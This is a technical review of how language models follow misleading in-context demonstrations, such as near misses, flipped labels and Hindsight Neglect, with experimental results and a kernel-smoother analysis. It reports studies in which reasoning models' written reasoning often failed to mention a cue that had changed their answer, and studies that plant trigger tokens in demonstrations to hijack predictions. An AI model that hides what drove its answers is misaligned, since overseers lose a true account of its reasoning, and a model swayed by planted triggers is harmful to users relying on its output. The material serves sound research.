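If we view the model as a smoother, using adjacent sentences spreads the weight more evenly across the examples, so random labels cancel out. Picking 16 sentences at random from the 4,096 most similar also worked well, while using the 16 most similar gave the worst results in every model tested.

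Replacing the labels in the examples with synonyms changes what the model copies but not the attention weights. Lyu and colleagues compared synonyms with the original labels and with random words. Models did best with synonyms and worst with the original labels, which suggests that the models mainly copied the exact word. A synonym still has the wrong meaning about half the time, so if the models had copied meanings, synonyms should have done more harm than random words, which have no relevant meaning.

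Lyu and colleagues then switched off the attention heads most responsible for copying. Performance improved for all three ways of choosing sentences, most for the nearest neighbours and least for adjacent sentences. Prompts with synonyms improved much less than prompts with the original labels. These results are evidence that copying through attention caused part of the harm.

The two changes together also helped under ordinary scoring, where the text comes before the label. On SST-2, a data set of film reviews, they raised GPT-J's accuracy from 66.1% to 82.6% and GPT-NeoX's from 73.8% to 87.8%.

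These remedies suit random labels, which contain no information worth copying. Near misses, however, have correct labels, and the same prompt may contain a true match whose label the model should copy. Replacing both demonstrations with less similar ones would also weaken the true match.

### Retrieved examples in newer models

Newer models also follow the labels of similar examples. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, had models assign political texts to categories such as types of protest or violence, and added the most similar texts from a training set as demonstrations. For reports of political violence, these demonstrations raised Mistral-7B's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.55 to 0.77. Randomly chosen demonstrations lowered the score in all 12 comparisons.

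Mishra and colleagues also predicted labels without a language model, by taking a vote among the labels of the retrieved examples. On the two tasks where retrieval helped substantially, this vote produced 74% to 93% of the improvement, so most of the useful information was in the labels of the similar texts. The models may have used those labels much as a smoother would, but similar overall scores do not prove that they agreed with the vote on individual texts.

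They then swapped two labels in the demonstrations, such as protest and rally, without changing the texts or their order. The predictions moved toward the swapped labels. Including the category definitions in the prompt reduced this effect but did not remove it.

Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, ran similar tests on current commercial decision models, which estimate how likely each option on a given list is to be the right one for a text. One of them, OpenAI Decisions, is based on the model gpt-6-luna. For each text, Bodner retrieved the 20 most similar labelled examples and put up to three per label in the request. When 30% of the labels in the pool of examples were wrong but easy to confuse with the right ones, accuracy fell by 7.0 points for a model called Jev and by an average of 12.6 points for six others. Four of those six were less accurate than they were without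 any examples.

Losing correct examples explains only part of this harm. Deleting examples lowered scores by 13.1 points less than mislabeling the same examples did, so the wrong labels themselves changed the models' answers.

Wrong labels also did more harm when they all gave the same wrong option than when they were spread over several. The extra drop was about 13 to 14 points for Jev and, on new test items, 2.8 to 10.1 points for the other six models. A smoother would show this pattern because it adds up the weights of examples with the same label, but so would a model that merely counted labels without comparing any texts.

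An experimenter could distinguish between the two explanations by moving a single wrong label from a distant example to the closest one, keeping the number of each label and their positions the same. A model that only counts labels would give the same answer, while a smoother would become more likely to follow the wrong label.

Newer versions can be less robust. On the same items, Jev 1.14 lost 3.7 points more to wrong labels than Jev 1.13. Bodner also sent the requests for one data set to the gpt-6-luna chat model. Wrong labels in the pool lowered its accuracy too, and concentrating them on one option lowered it further.

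### When all demonstrations have the same label

*In-Context Fixation* studies how the set of labels in the demonstrations affects a model's answers. In its main task, a model reads a short description, such as one of an animal that barks and fetches sticks, and answers "dog" or "cat". When all eight demonstrations were labeled "cat", six models scored between 0% and 12% on descriptions of dogs. With balanced labels, four of the six scored only 51% to 60% on the same descriptions, close to guessing. The clearest drop was in Qwen3-8B, from 86% with balanced labels to 0% when every label was "cat".

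The figures cover only descriptions of dogs. A model that always answered "cat" would get all of these wrong and all descriptions of cats right, so its accuracy over both classes would be 50%. The collapse is therefore better described as a switch to a constant answer than as a loss of all ability.

A smoother of any bandwidth would also answer "cat", because averaging identical labels gives the same label. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about whether the models give similar demonstrations more weight.

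Another test replaced the labels with five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", in varying order. Four models put 42% to 67% of the probability on these words and less than 0.2% on "dog". *In-Context Fixation* concludes that models treat the labels in the prompt as the only possible answers.

That conclusion is too strong for ordinary words, where the label set strongly influences these models' answers but doesn't strictly limit them. In a version with four animals, the demonstrations used only the labels "cat", "bird" and "fish", and the right answer was "dog". Pythia-1B almost never gave that answer, but Llama-3.2-1B gave it 44% of the time and Qwen3-8B 46%.

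### Does the model know the right answer before it gives the wrong one?

To find where the constant answer arises, *In-Context Fixation* uses activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. Pythia-1B was given the same description of a dog twice, once after balanced labels and once after eight "cat" labels. Copying the output of the attention heads in three of the model's 16 layers from the balanced run into the "cat" run raised the probability of "dog" from 4.8% to 43.1%, close to the balanced run's 44.3%. Patching other sets of three layers restored much less of that probability on average.

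So the output of these three layers is enough to restore the answer. But switching off the heads that most strongly promoted "cat" did not stop the model from answering "cat", so the effect does not depend on those heads alone. Other parts of the network may compensate for their loss.

A second method, the logit lens, reads the vectors in a middle layer as if they were the model's final output. In layers 9 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B, "dog" scored higher than "cat" for nearly all descriptions of dogs, even after eight "cat" labels. By layer 14, that share had fallen to 0%. *In-Context Fixation* interprets this as later layers overriding a correct answer.

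Two details weaken this interpretation. The figure also fell from nearly 100% to 49% with balanced labels, so much of the drop occurs without identical labels. And the figures cover only descriptions of dogs, so a middle layer that favoured "dog" for every input would score 100% too. Testing the same layers on descriptions of cats would show whether they distinguish the two animals.

### Is a constant answer a mistake?

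Eight identical labels are good evidence that the answer is always the same. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the rule is "always answer cat" and a 99% chance that the task is to name the animal, with dogs and cats equally common. The constant rule always produces eight "cat" labels, while the naming task produces them only 1 time in 256, so the reader should now favour the constant rule by about 2.6 to 1.

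This also fits the sharp change in Qwen3-8B's accuracy. It got 42% of the descriptions of dogs right with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label, but none right with eight "cat" labels. A single counterexample shows that the answer isn't always "cat", so removing it should have a large effect.

*In-Context Fixation* argues against this explanation because models still use varied nonsense labels, which match no sensible task. But those labels are also evidence about the task. A person who saw eight descriptions followed by words like "foo" and "vex" would probably not answer "dog" either. A correct answer in the middle layers doesn't rule out the explanation either, since a model could recognise a dog and still follow a rule to answer "cat".

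The effect of order is harder to explain as reasonable inference. One correct "dog" demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last, but had no effect when it came first. Order should not matter to a reader who treats the demonstrations as independent examples of one rule. A model that repeated the most recent label would produce these results, because all the scored items are descriptions of dogs.

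In practice, a search for similar examples often returns several with the same label. If they are near misses, the model may answer wrongly only because it has seen no other label. As with entrainment, balancing the labels avoids this problem, but tests of near-miss matching also need to vary the order of the labels.

### Labels that contradict what the model knows

Flipped labels test whether a model follows its demonstrations over its prior knowledge. If every positive review is labeled "negative" and every negative review "positive", the demonstrations are consistent but contradict the labels' usual meanings. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* tested flipped labels on eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, with up to eight demonstrations, and concluded that models of this size cannot learn them from a prompt.

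Its main evidence is an "override rate" of zero. This rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. Since these labels always differ, the rate would be zero for any model, including one that followed the flipped labels every time.

The paper's other figures are more useful. These are for an instruction-tuned Llama model with eight billion parameters:

| Data set | Accuracy without demonstrations | With 8 correct demonstrations | With 8 flipped demonstrations | Answers that match the flipped labels |
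|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| IMDB, film reviews | 92.4% | 93.7% | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| AG News, topics | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% | 20.8% |
| QQP, duplicate questions | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% | 28.4% |

On film reviews, flipped labels cut accuracy by 5 to 10 points after one demonstration and by more than 40 points after eight, when the model followed the flipped labels about as often as the true ones. Since the effect grew with the number of demonstrations, more than eight might have led the model to follow the flipped labels more often. The prompt also told the model to classify the sentiment of the review, which favoured the true labels.

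The results for duplicate questions do not fit this pattern. Flipped labels raised accuracy from 41% to 72%. Neither copying nor strong prior knowledge easily explains this increase. The demonstrations may have helped the model with some other aspect of the task.

By contrast, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) found in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* that all seven models they tested, each with roughly one billion parameters, learned flipped labels. They measured this by scoring answers against the flipped labels with and without demonstrations.

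Much of the disagreement comes from how the effect is measured. Without demonstrations, the Llama model got 90.4% of the SST-2 reviews right, so at most about 10% of its answers matched the flipped labels. With eight flipped demonstrations, 53% matched. Wang and colleagues' measure counts this as a gain of about 43 points, while *Semantic Anchors* counts it as a failure because the model did not reliably apply the new rule. Both descriptions fit a model influenced about equally by the demonstrations and its prior knowledge.

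Wang and colleagues also varied the share of correct labels and, contrary to Min and colleagues, found that it affected performance. When at most a quarter of the labels were correct, adding demonstrations made performance worse. When three quarters were correct, adding demonstrations helped five of the seven models.

Two of the seven were Mamba models, which have no attention heads and instead process text in order, keeping a running summary of fixed size. They also responded to flipped labels, so following the labels in a prompt does not by itself show that a model uses attention as a smoother.

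A model may follow a label's familiar meaning even when written instructions redefine it. Mishra and colleagues swapped the category definitions in the prompt and gave no demonstrations. For protest events, Mistral-7B's answers matched the new definitions 11% of the time and the original ones 56%. The models followed the new definitions much more often when the prompt also included demonstrations that used them. Instructions can still help, as Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*. Models trained on a task with flipped answers did better when told in the prompt that the answers were flipped.

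### Arbitrary labels and frontier models

When labels are arbitrary, such as "blorp" for cats, a model can learn them only from the demonstrations, not from prior knowledge. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) used such labels for images in four categories. With eight demonstrations, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Amazon Nova models scored between 50% and 89%, compared with 25% for guessing, so they did learn which label went with which kind of image.

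With ordinary, correct labels, three of the four models stayed accurate, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 88% without demonstrations to 12% with a few, then partly recovered. This was a single run with at most 40 images, so 12% means no more than five right answers. The sample is too small to show that the model did worse than guessing, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

No wrong label caused this drop. A habit of repeating the most recent label might explain part of it, but because the four labels were equally common, the habit alone would give about 25% accuracy. Among the smaller models, Qwen2-VL-2B fell from 94% to 43% after a single correct demonstration and rose to 61% after two. One demonstration shows the model only one label, which may have contributed to the fall. Rostami did not vary how closely the demonstrations resembled the test image, so the results are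 not evidence of near-miss matching.

### Correct labels on similar examples

Near misses have correct labels, so the most relevant cases are those where similar, correctly labelled examples mislead a model. *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (Gao, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) describes one from a task with 28 labels, most of them emotions. The test input, "Ok! I like making friends", has the label "love". An ordinary search returned other comments about friends and parties, which shared the input's topic but not its emotion, and the model answered "joy".

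On this task, the smaller of two models did slightly worse with retrieved examples than with none. Its F1 score was 40.5 without examples, 38.3 with the four most similar examples and 37.5 with eight.

Gao and colleagues tried to choose more useful examples. Their method first finds the model's two most likely labels for the input without any demonstrations, then keeps only the similar examples that have one of those labels. It can also narrow these to examples that the model, without demonstrations, mistook for the other label. For the comment about friends, the two labels were "love" and "joy", and the model answered correctly with the new examples.

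Averaged over three tasks and both models, limiting the labels improved the F1 score by 1.5 points over ordinary retrieval. Adding the other two requirements brought the gain to 2.2 and then 2.6 points, so more than half of the improvement came with the limit on labels. Gao and colleagues attribute much of the success to how often the two likely labels include the right one. The method may work largely by narrowing the label set, and only partly by helping the model compare examples on the right feature.

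If the model's predictions for the sorting prompt were split between Refund/Exchange and Order Tracking, such a method would look for messages with those labels. It might find another jacket message, this one about a late delivery. That example would share both the wording and the intent of the test input, so it would compete directly with the refund demonstration.

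## What happens when examples agree with the test input on the wrong feature?

Suppose a kernel smoother compares messages on two features: content, which decides the right answer, and surface, which does not. The squared distance between two messages is

w_c × (difference in content)² + w_s × (difference in surface)²,

where w_c and w_s set how much each difference counts. Demonstration A shares the test input's content but not its surface, while demonstration B shares its surface but not its content. If each difference has size one, A's squared distance from the test input is w_s and B's is w_c. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth h, B's weight divided by A's is

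exp(−w_c/2h²) / exp(−w_s/2h²) = exp((w_s − w_c) / 2h²).

If w_s is larger than w_c, this ratio is above one at every bandwidth, so B always outweighs A. Narrowing the bandwidth only makes the error more certain. With w_c = 1 and w_s = 1.2, the shares are:

| Bandwidth | B's weight relative to A's | B's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | over 99.9% |

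In the sorting prompt, A is the order-tracking demonstration and B is the refund demonstration about the jacket. At a bandwidth of 0.2, it would take 13 demonstrations like A to outweigh B. The error comes from the similarity measure, which no bandwidth can fix. Training can fix it by changing w_c and w_s, as it did in the heads that learned to ignore irrelevant directions.

### Shortcuts planted in demonstrations

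Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, tested this conflict in real language models. Each prompt contained four demonstrations of a task such as judging whether a film review is positive. They added a trigger to every demonstration with one of the labels, say positive, and left the labels correct. The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same trigger to test inputs with the other label. A negative review with the trigger matches the negative demonstrations in content but shares the trigger with the positive ones.

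The table gives averages over three sets of reviews and one set of offensive posts, for four sizes of OPT, a family of open models:

| Parameters | Accuracy without triggers | Drop with the word, in points | Drop with the sentence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84% | 9 | 30 |
| 2.7 billion | 83% | 5 | 31 |
| 6.7 billion | 87% | 9 | 30 |
| 13 billion | 90% | 19 | 33 |

The harm came mainly from the match between triggers in the demonstrations and triggers in the test inputs. When triggers appeared in only one of the two, accuracy changed by just a few points.

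Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts, but their evidence is uneven. The word trigger harmed the largest OPT model about twice as much as the others, while the sentence trigger harmed all sizes about equally. On product reviews, the sentence trigger harmed the largest model least. They also compared two GPT-2 models, but the smaller one was close to guessing even without triggers, so its smaller average drop is weak evidence of resistance.

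A second task gave the opposite result. The models had to extract the name of a film's director, and in the demonstrations a trigger appeared on both sides of that name. In the test inputs, it surrounded an actor's name instead. When the trigger was a word, the drop shrank from 15.6 points in the smallest OPT model to 6.6 in the largest.

Less artificial features also worked as triggers. When the demonstrations with one label were written in a Shakespearean or biblical style, accuracy fell noticeably on test inputs that had the same style but the other label. Choosing the demonstrations that gave the best accuracy on ordinary inputs did not prevent the effect.

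### Sentence patterns that go with one answer

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a related test on the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using HANS, a data set of sentence pairs built around superficial patterns. For example, "The professors knew that the students ran" implies that the students ran, but "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" does not imply that the tourists shouted.

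Each prompt contained eight sentence pairs with the same pattern and the same label, plus eight ordinary pairs with the other label. All 2,000 test pairs had the pattern, and in half of them the second sentence followed from the first. A model that matched on sentence pattern would give the same answer every time, so it would score 100% on one half and 0% on the other, or 50% overall.

These are the results when all eight patterned examples had the label "does not follow":

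| Pattern | Model | Accuracy without demonstrations (gap) | Accuracy with them (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive voice | GPT-3.5 | 100% (1) | 95% (8) |
| | GPT-4 | 100% (0) | 100% (0) |
| Relative clause after the subject | GPT-3.5 | 91% (10) | 90% (6) |
| | GPT-4 | 95% (9) | 100% (0) |
| Prepositional phrase | GPT-3.5 | 89% (16) | 85% (22) |
| | GPT-4 | 96% (8) | 100% (0) |
| Clause after "knew" or "believed" | GPT-3.5 | 59% (81) | 78% (30) |
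| | GPT-4 | 58% (84) | 51% (98) |

GPT-4 made essentially no errors on three of these patterns, although every lookalike in the prompt had the same label. On the fourth, it almost always gave the same answer, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the demonstrations. But GPT-4 already had a gap of 84 points on that pattern without demonstrations, so it may never have been good at the distinction. The same demonstrations helped GPT-3.5. Across all the patterns they tested, Wang and colleagues found GPT-3.5 easier to mislead than GPT-4, whereas Tang and colleagues reported that larger models were easier to mislead.

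*DecodingTrust* also tests near misses more directly. For each test input, Wang and colleagues put a counterfactual in the prompt, which is a version of the input with small edits that change the correct label. The counterfactual appeared with its own correct label, either as the only demonstration or as the last of 17. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, the counterfactuals helped GPT-3.5 and left GPT-4 about the same. They clearly helped both models on four grammatical tasks. A smoother that matched on wording would instead have given the counterfactual the most weight and copied its label, which is wrong for the test input.

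This is good evidence against near-miss matching in these two models, although when a task has only two labels, a model can get the right answer by choosing the label the lookalike does not have. Qiu and colleagues' edited demonstrations did mislead Llama-2-7B, but only when there were many of them.

### Hindsight Neglect

The best-known test of misleading demonstrations is Hindsight Neglect. It was a winning entry in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, *Inverse Scaling*, 2023). The model must judge whether someone made the right decision by taking a bet. In one question, David has a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of earning 5. He plays and earns 5 dollars. The bet loses 46.70 dollars on average, so the right answer is no.

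The prompt gives ten solved examples before the question. In each example, the outcome matches the expected value, so good bets win and bad bets lose. The labels are correct, but a model could produce all of them from the outcome alone. In the test questions, the outcome never matches the expected value.

Small models scored about 50%, as guessing would. Accuracy fell below that as models grew, which means that they were consistently giving the answer that the outcome suggests. GPT-4, however, did well. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, found the same reversal within one family, Google's PaLM models. They also tried adding a solved question from the test set, together with its own ten examples, and separately a solution with written reasoning:

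| PaLM size | Original prompt | With a solved test question | With a worked solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 47% | 53% | 55% |
| 8 billion | 20% | 21% | 57% |
| 62 billion | 45% | 63% | 91% |
| 540 billion | 88% | 84% | 97% |

Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can neither read off the outcome nor work out the expected value, medium-sized models can only read off the outcome, and large models can do both. In terms of the derivation, a medium-sized model has a small w_c because it barely represents the feature that decides the answer. The worked solution supports this explanation, since it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 20% to 57%, while the model scored 14% with the same solution without the reasoning.

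Another winning entry, Repetitive Algebra, resembles the two-feature contest even more closely. In the published example, the model must solve −11 = c + −50, whose answer is 39. An earlier demonstration has the same numbers and answer but uses the letter a instead of c. The last demonstration uses the letter c but has different numbers, and its answer is 35. Some larger models tended to answer 35. This could be a near miss on the letter, but McKenzie and colleagues attribute it to a preference for the most recent answer, and the example fits both explanations. PaLM's accuracy rose steadily with size, from 22% to 91%, and GPT-4 was nearly perfect.

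### What reasoning models do

The finding that larger models do worse on Hindsight Neglect no longer describes strong models, though the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still gives the task as an example. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested both tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, which can write out long reasoning before they answer. Most of these models were close to perfect, and the length of the reasoning made little difference. Both tasks had been public for over two years by then, so the models may have seen them in training.

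New shortcuts can still sway reasoning models. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) put a black square next to the right option in every example of a multiple-choice prompt. The examples were easy questions that the models could answer without the square. In the test question, the square was next to an option that could be wrong. The study tested several cues, including this one, and they typically changed 10% to 30% of the reasoning models' answers, compared with 1% to 5% from chance variation.

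When the square changed an answer, the three reasoning models' outputs mentioned its influence in 17% to 35% of cases. In one case, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking calculated a different answer but then chose the marked one, writing, "This suggests the user wants me to follow the format". A model that reasons like this has inferred a rule from the examples and given it priority, rather than mistaken one question for another. The other changed answers came without such an explanation, so they may have had a different cause.

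Reasoning models can also look up similar examples explicitly. Gema and colleagues asked models to predict students' grades from habits such as study time, sleep and stress. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. Without examples, Claude Opus 4 relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress the longer it reasoned. Giving it 8 or 16 students with known grades as examples largely corrected this. In their written reasoning, models searched for the students most similar to the new one and used those students' grades as a guide, much as a smoother would.

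Gema and colleagues chose these students at random, so the examples preserved the real link between study and grades. The experiment shows that representative examples can correct a model's reliance on a spurious feature. It does not show that models would avoid being misled by examples in which stress happened to go with high grades.

Misleading material in the question itself remains a problem. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring. Models that reason by default were more accurate than models that cannot reason (67% compared with 44%), but the red herring lowered every group's accuracy by about 11 to 14 percentage points. These prompts did not use misleading demonstrations, so the result shows only that reasoning does not automatically protect a model from irrelevant information. Similar problems may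 arise when AI agents retrieve records of their earlier work, and *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) studies spurious correlations in those records.

### Is it a mistake to follow a pattern that fits every example?

In Hindsight Neglect, "say yes if the person won" fits all ten examples as well as the intended rule does. Suppose a reader starts with odds of three to one in favour of the intended rule. Both rules predict every label, so the odds stay the same however many examples the reader sees. If a model starts out favouring the other rule, its answers are wrong even though its reasoning about the evidence is sound. McKenzie and colleagues describe the task as underspecified and compare the failure to goal misgeneralization, such as when Gopher unnecessarily asked about the value of 6.

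How convincing this defence is depends on what else the prompt contains. It is convincing for the black squares, because a user who marks every right answer may want the model to use the marks. It is weaker for Hindsight Neglect, where the question is about the decision rather than the result, and crowd workers who checked a sample of the questions agreed with the intended answer every time. It is weakest for the planted triggers, because the labels in those prompts, such as "positive" and "negative", leave little doubt that the task is about sentiment.

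Matching on the wrong feature helps to explain why stronger models sometimes follow shortcuts more than weaker ones. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sixteen negative film reviews, added the meaningless token "cf" to eight of them, and changed the labels of those eight to positive. GPT-4 labelled 89% of test reviews containing the token as positive, while GPT-3.5 did so for 30%. GPT-4 still classified 95% of ordinary reviews correctly.

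These labels are wrong, but only the token separates the two groups, so a good learner should conclude that the token matters. When Wang and colleagues instead started from a random mix of reviews, many of the sentences with the token were positive anyway, and GPT-4 followed the token only 11% of the time. How often GPT-4 followed the token therefore depended on how clearly the examples supported the rule.

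*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys many such experiments and lists several in which larger models were more prone to shortcuts. One explanation it discusses is that larger models are better at learning new links between inputs and labels from a prompt, including links the user did not intend. The survey distinguishes these shortcuts from preferences a model brings from training. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), for example, studies correlations between syntax and subject area, which would affect a model even if its prompt contained no demonstrations.

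### Prompts that separate inference from retrieval

Planted triggers, the patterned HANS examples and Hindsight Neglect all pair A-type demonstrations with B-type ones. This design alone cannot show why a model errs, because a smoother with too large a w_s and a model that has inferred the surface rule both choose B's label. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs a demonstration that rules out the surface rule without resembling the test input.

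In the sorting prompt, such a demonstration could be a message from someone who wants to return a kettle, with the label Refund/Exchange. It mentions no jacket, so the jacket cannot be what makes a message a refund request. It also differs from the test input in both product and intent. The two explanations predict different effects from adding it, and from adding other kinds of message:

| Added demonstration | If the model had inferred the surface rule | If the model retrieves by surface similarity |
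|---|---|---|
| Unwanted kettle, Refund/Exchange | The error should disappear | No help, or slightly more errors |
| Late kettle, Order Tracking | No change, since both rules fit | Fewer errors if the bandwidth is wide |
| Another unwanted jacket, Refund/Exchange | No change, since both rules fit | More errors |
| Another late jacket, Order Tracking | The error should disappear | Fewer errors, because this is the closest match |

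The last row shows why not every clarifying example makes a good test. An example with a late jacket rules out the surface rule, but it also gives the smoother a better match.

The solved question in the PaLM experiment could be of either helpful kind, since it was a random bet whose expected value and outcome disagreed. The 8-billion-parameter model hardly improved with it, so the ambiguity of the original prompt cannot fully explain the model's errors. However, the prompt also contained ten other examples that fit both rules, and a wide smoother could have averaged them with the solved question. A model that couldn't work out the expected value would also have failed to benefit.

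Si and colleagues measured how much clarifying examples help with ambiguous prompts like the one about film and restaurant reviews. Without such examples, both GPT-3 models they tested relied much more on sentiment than on features such as length or punctuation. On tasks with pairs of texts, the original GPT-3 tended to rely more on shallow features such as shared words, while a version trained to follow instructions relied more on meaning.

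Replacing some examples with ones that fit only the intended feature raised accuracy, but the models still made many errors. When the intended feature was the usual one for the task, such as whether a comment is toxic, accuracy rose from 40% to 52% for the original model and from 59% to 69% for the instruction-tuned model. (These averages leave out sentiment, which the models already preferred.) When the intended feature was an alternative such as length, accuracy rose from 47% to 66% and from 31% to 52%, respectively. Guessing would give 50%. The models therefore often kept using a feature that the prompt had ruled out, so these errors were not reasonable inferences from ambiguous evidence.

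In prompts with eight demonstrations, Tang and colleagues put the trigger in either one or all four of those with the target label. A single trigger did more harm than four, which is hard to explain on either account. When only one demonstration has the trigger, the other three show that the label also occurs without it, which should weaken the inferred rule. A smoother should also be less misled, because those three no longer share the trigger with the test input. Perhaps a feature that occurs only once stands out more, but the experiment did not test this.

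The cleanest design is partial exposure, from *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021). Suppose a learner sees that a red circle and a red square have one label and a blue square has another, and must then label a blue circle. Only colour explains all three labels. A learner that follows the colour rule gives the blue circle the blue square's label, as people typically do. A learner that goes by overall similarity has no clear choice, because the red circle and the blue square each share one feature with the blue circle.

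Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave this test to several transformers in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*. The small models they trained on artificial data chose the two labels equally often when the examples were in the prompt, as a smoother with equal weights and a narrow bandwidth would. The same kind of model followed the rule every time when it had instead learned the examples during training.

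Chan and colleagues then tested language models on examples that used words for colours and shapes, with nonsense words as labels. A model with 70 billion parameters tended to go by colour anyway, so they compared its answers with those it gave when both features predicted the label equally well. It shifted towards whichever feature determined the label, so it partly followed the rule. A 7-billion-parameter model shifted less, and a model with one billion parameters relied almost entirely on similarity.

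This trend may explain why results on model size conflict. A larger model that infers simple rules from its examples could follow a planted word when the examples fit both "reviews with this word are positive" and the intended rule. When the other examples fit only the intended rule, the same model could label the input correctly despite a near miss.

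## Can training teach a model to tell a near miss from a real match?

If a model ranks a near miss above a true match, changing the bandwidth won't correct the ranking, but further training might change what the model treats as similar. One way is to fine-tune the model (continue its training on a smaller data set) with demonstrations in the prompt. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) show in *Contrast Matters* that the result depends on how those demonstrations relate to the test input.

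### Fine-tuning with demonstrations in the prompt

In ordinary fine-tuning, the model sees an input and learns to produce the right output. In the version that Malu and colleagues study, each training prompt also contains up to five other solved examples of the same task. Training raises the average of

log P(y\* | C, x\*),

where x\* is the test input, y\* is the right output and C is the set of demonstrations. The aim is a model that knows the task but can still make use of examples that users add later, without more training.

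They compared three ways of choosing C:

- Random contexts contain examples drawn without regard to the test input.
- Similar contexts contain the examples closest to the test input according to BM25, a search method based on shared words.
- Contrastive contexts are a mixture. Half are random and a quarter are similar. The remaining quarter combine one example, drawn with a probability proportional to its similarity, with random ones. In a tenth of the random and similar contexts, a paraphrase of the test input with the right output replaces one demonstration.

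In their main experiments, Malu and colleagues fine-tuned four models of one to eight billion parameters to translate from English into German, Hindi, Tamil and Lithuanian. They tested each model in each language on a general test set and a specialised one, such as medical or legal text, for a total of 32 configurations. At test time, the five demonstrations ranged from unrelated sentences to a paraphrase of the test input. They then grouped the results by how similar the closest demonstration was to the test input.

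Models trained on random contexts translated about equally well at every level of similarity. They barely improved even when the prompt included a paraphrase and its translation, and they did worse than models fine-tuned without any demonstrations. Models trained on similar contexts used close examples, but were the weakest of the fine-tuned models when no close example was available. Models trained on contrastive contexts performed best or nearly best at every level of similarity.

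The pattern was similar when models turned questions into SQL, a language for searching databases, and requests in Spanish, German and French into formal commands. The SQL data set was so small that a search often found nothing close. Similar contexts were therefore nearly random and did no harm at low similarity. On an artificial task with strings of letters, however, similar contexts beat contrastive ones except when the demonstrations were very close to the test input.

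### Three probes

A model could produce these results by relying on its weights, using relevant demonstrations, or copying whatever is in the prompt. Malu and colleagues used a separate probe to track each of these during training. Below, ŷ is the model's output with the demonstrations in the prompt, and ŷ₀ is its output without them. K measures how similar two inputs are, and sim measures how similar two outputs are.

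| Probe | Demonstrations | Score, averaged over test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| In-weights learning | random | sim(ŷ, ŷ₀) |
| In-context learning | a paraphrase of x\* with output y\*, the rest random | Σⱼ K(x\*, xⱼ) sim(ŷ, yⱼ) / Σⱼ K(x\*, xⱼ) |
| Blind copying | the same, but with the outputs shuffled so that none is next to its own input | the highest sim(ŷ, yᵢ), leaving out the output next to the paraphrase |

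The first score is high if irrelevant demonstrations don't change the translation. The second score has the form of a kernel smoother. If the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.9 and four random sentences have 0.1 each, the paraphrase's output gets 69% of the weight, so this score mostly measures how closely the model follows the relevant example.

In the third probe, a model that matched inputs by similarity would give the wrong output now paired with the paraphrase. A model that copied without comparing inputs might give any of the other outputs. Such scrambled prompts do not occur in training or in use, and Malu and colleagues describe the probe as a deliberate stress test.

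With random contexts, the in-weights score rose during training while the in-context score fell steadily. This makes sense because the translation of an unrelated sentence is little help in finding the right answer, so training doesn't reward the model for using it. The fall is more telling because a model that translates well from its weights also produces output close to y\*, which should raise the in-context score.

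With similar contexts, the in-context score held steady or rose, but the in-weights score stayed clearly lower than with the other methods. The model has less need to learn the task when the prompt regularly contains something close to the answer, and little need to work out which demonstration matters when all of them are related.

The copying score was also higher with similar contexts, but only mildly and not consistently. Malu and colleagues attribute this to natural variety in the data, since many inputs have no close neighbours and so get mixed contexts anyway. The score could also make a model look like a blind copier when it isn't, because y\* is still in the prompt after the shuffle, next to an unrelated input, and the model could copy it after recognising it as the right translation.

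Two examples from ordinary, unshuffled prompts are easier to interpret. The model trained on similar contexts was asked to translate "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into Tamil, but it reproduced the Tamil for a sentence about a fire at Iraq's Abu Ghraib prison. The two sentences shared only the word "Iraq." Another such model, translating a sentence about adverse reactions in clinical trials, gave the Lithuanian for "Each tablet contains 121.3 mg lactose." The models trained on contrastive contexts tried to translate the test sentence in both cases. The first error looks like near-miss matching on a single word, but Malu and colleagues picked these examples as illustrations and do not report how often such errors occur.

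### What kind of contrast helps

Malu and colleagues removed parts of the contrastive mixture to see which mattered. Removing the paraphrases lowered accuracy when the test prompt contained a very close example, and removing the naturally similar examples lowered it at medium similarity. Adding a paraphrase of every training input to the pool and then always retrieving the closest examples worked well at high similarity but caused a large drop in accuracy at low similarity. Training on close matches therefore seems to help only if the model also trains on prompts without them.

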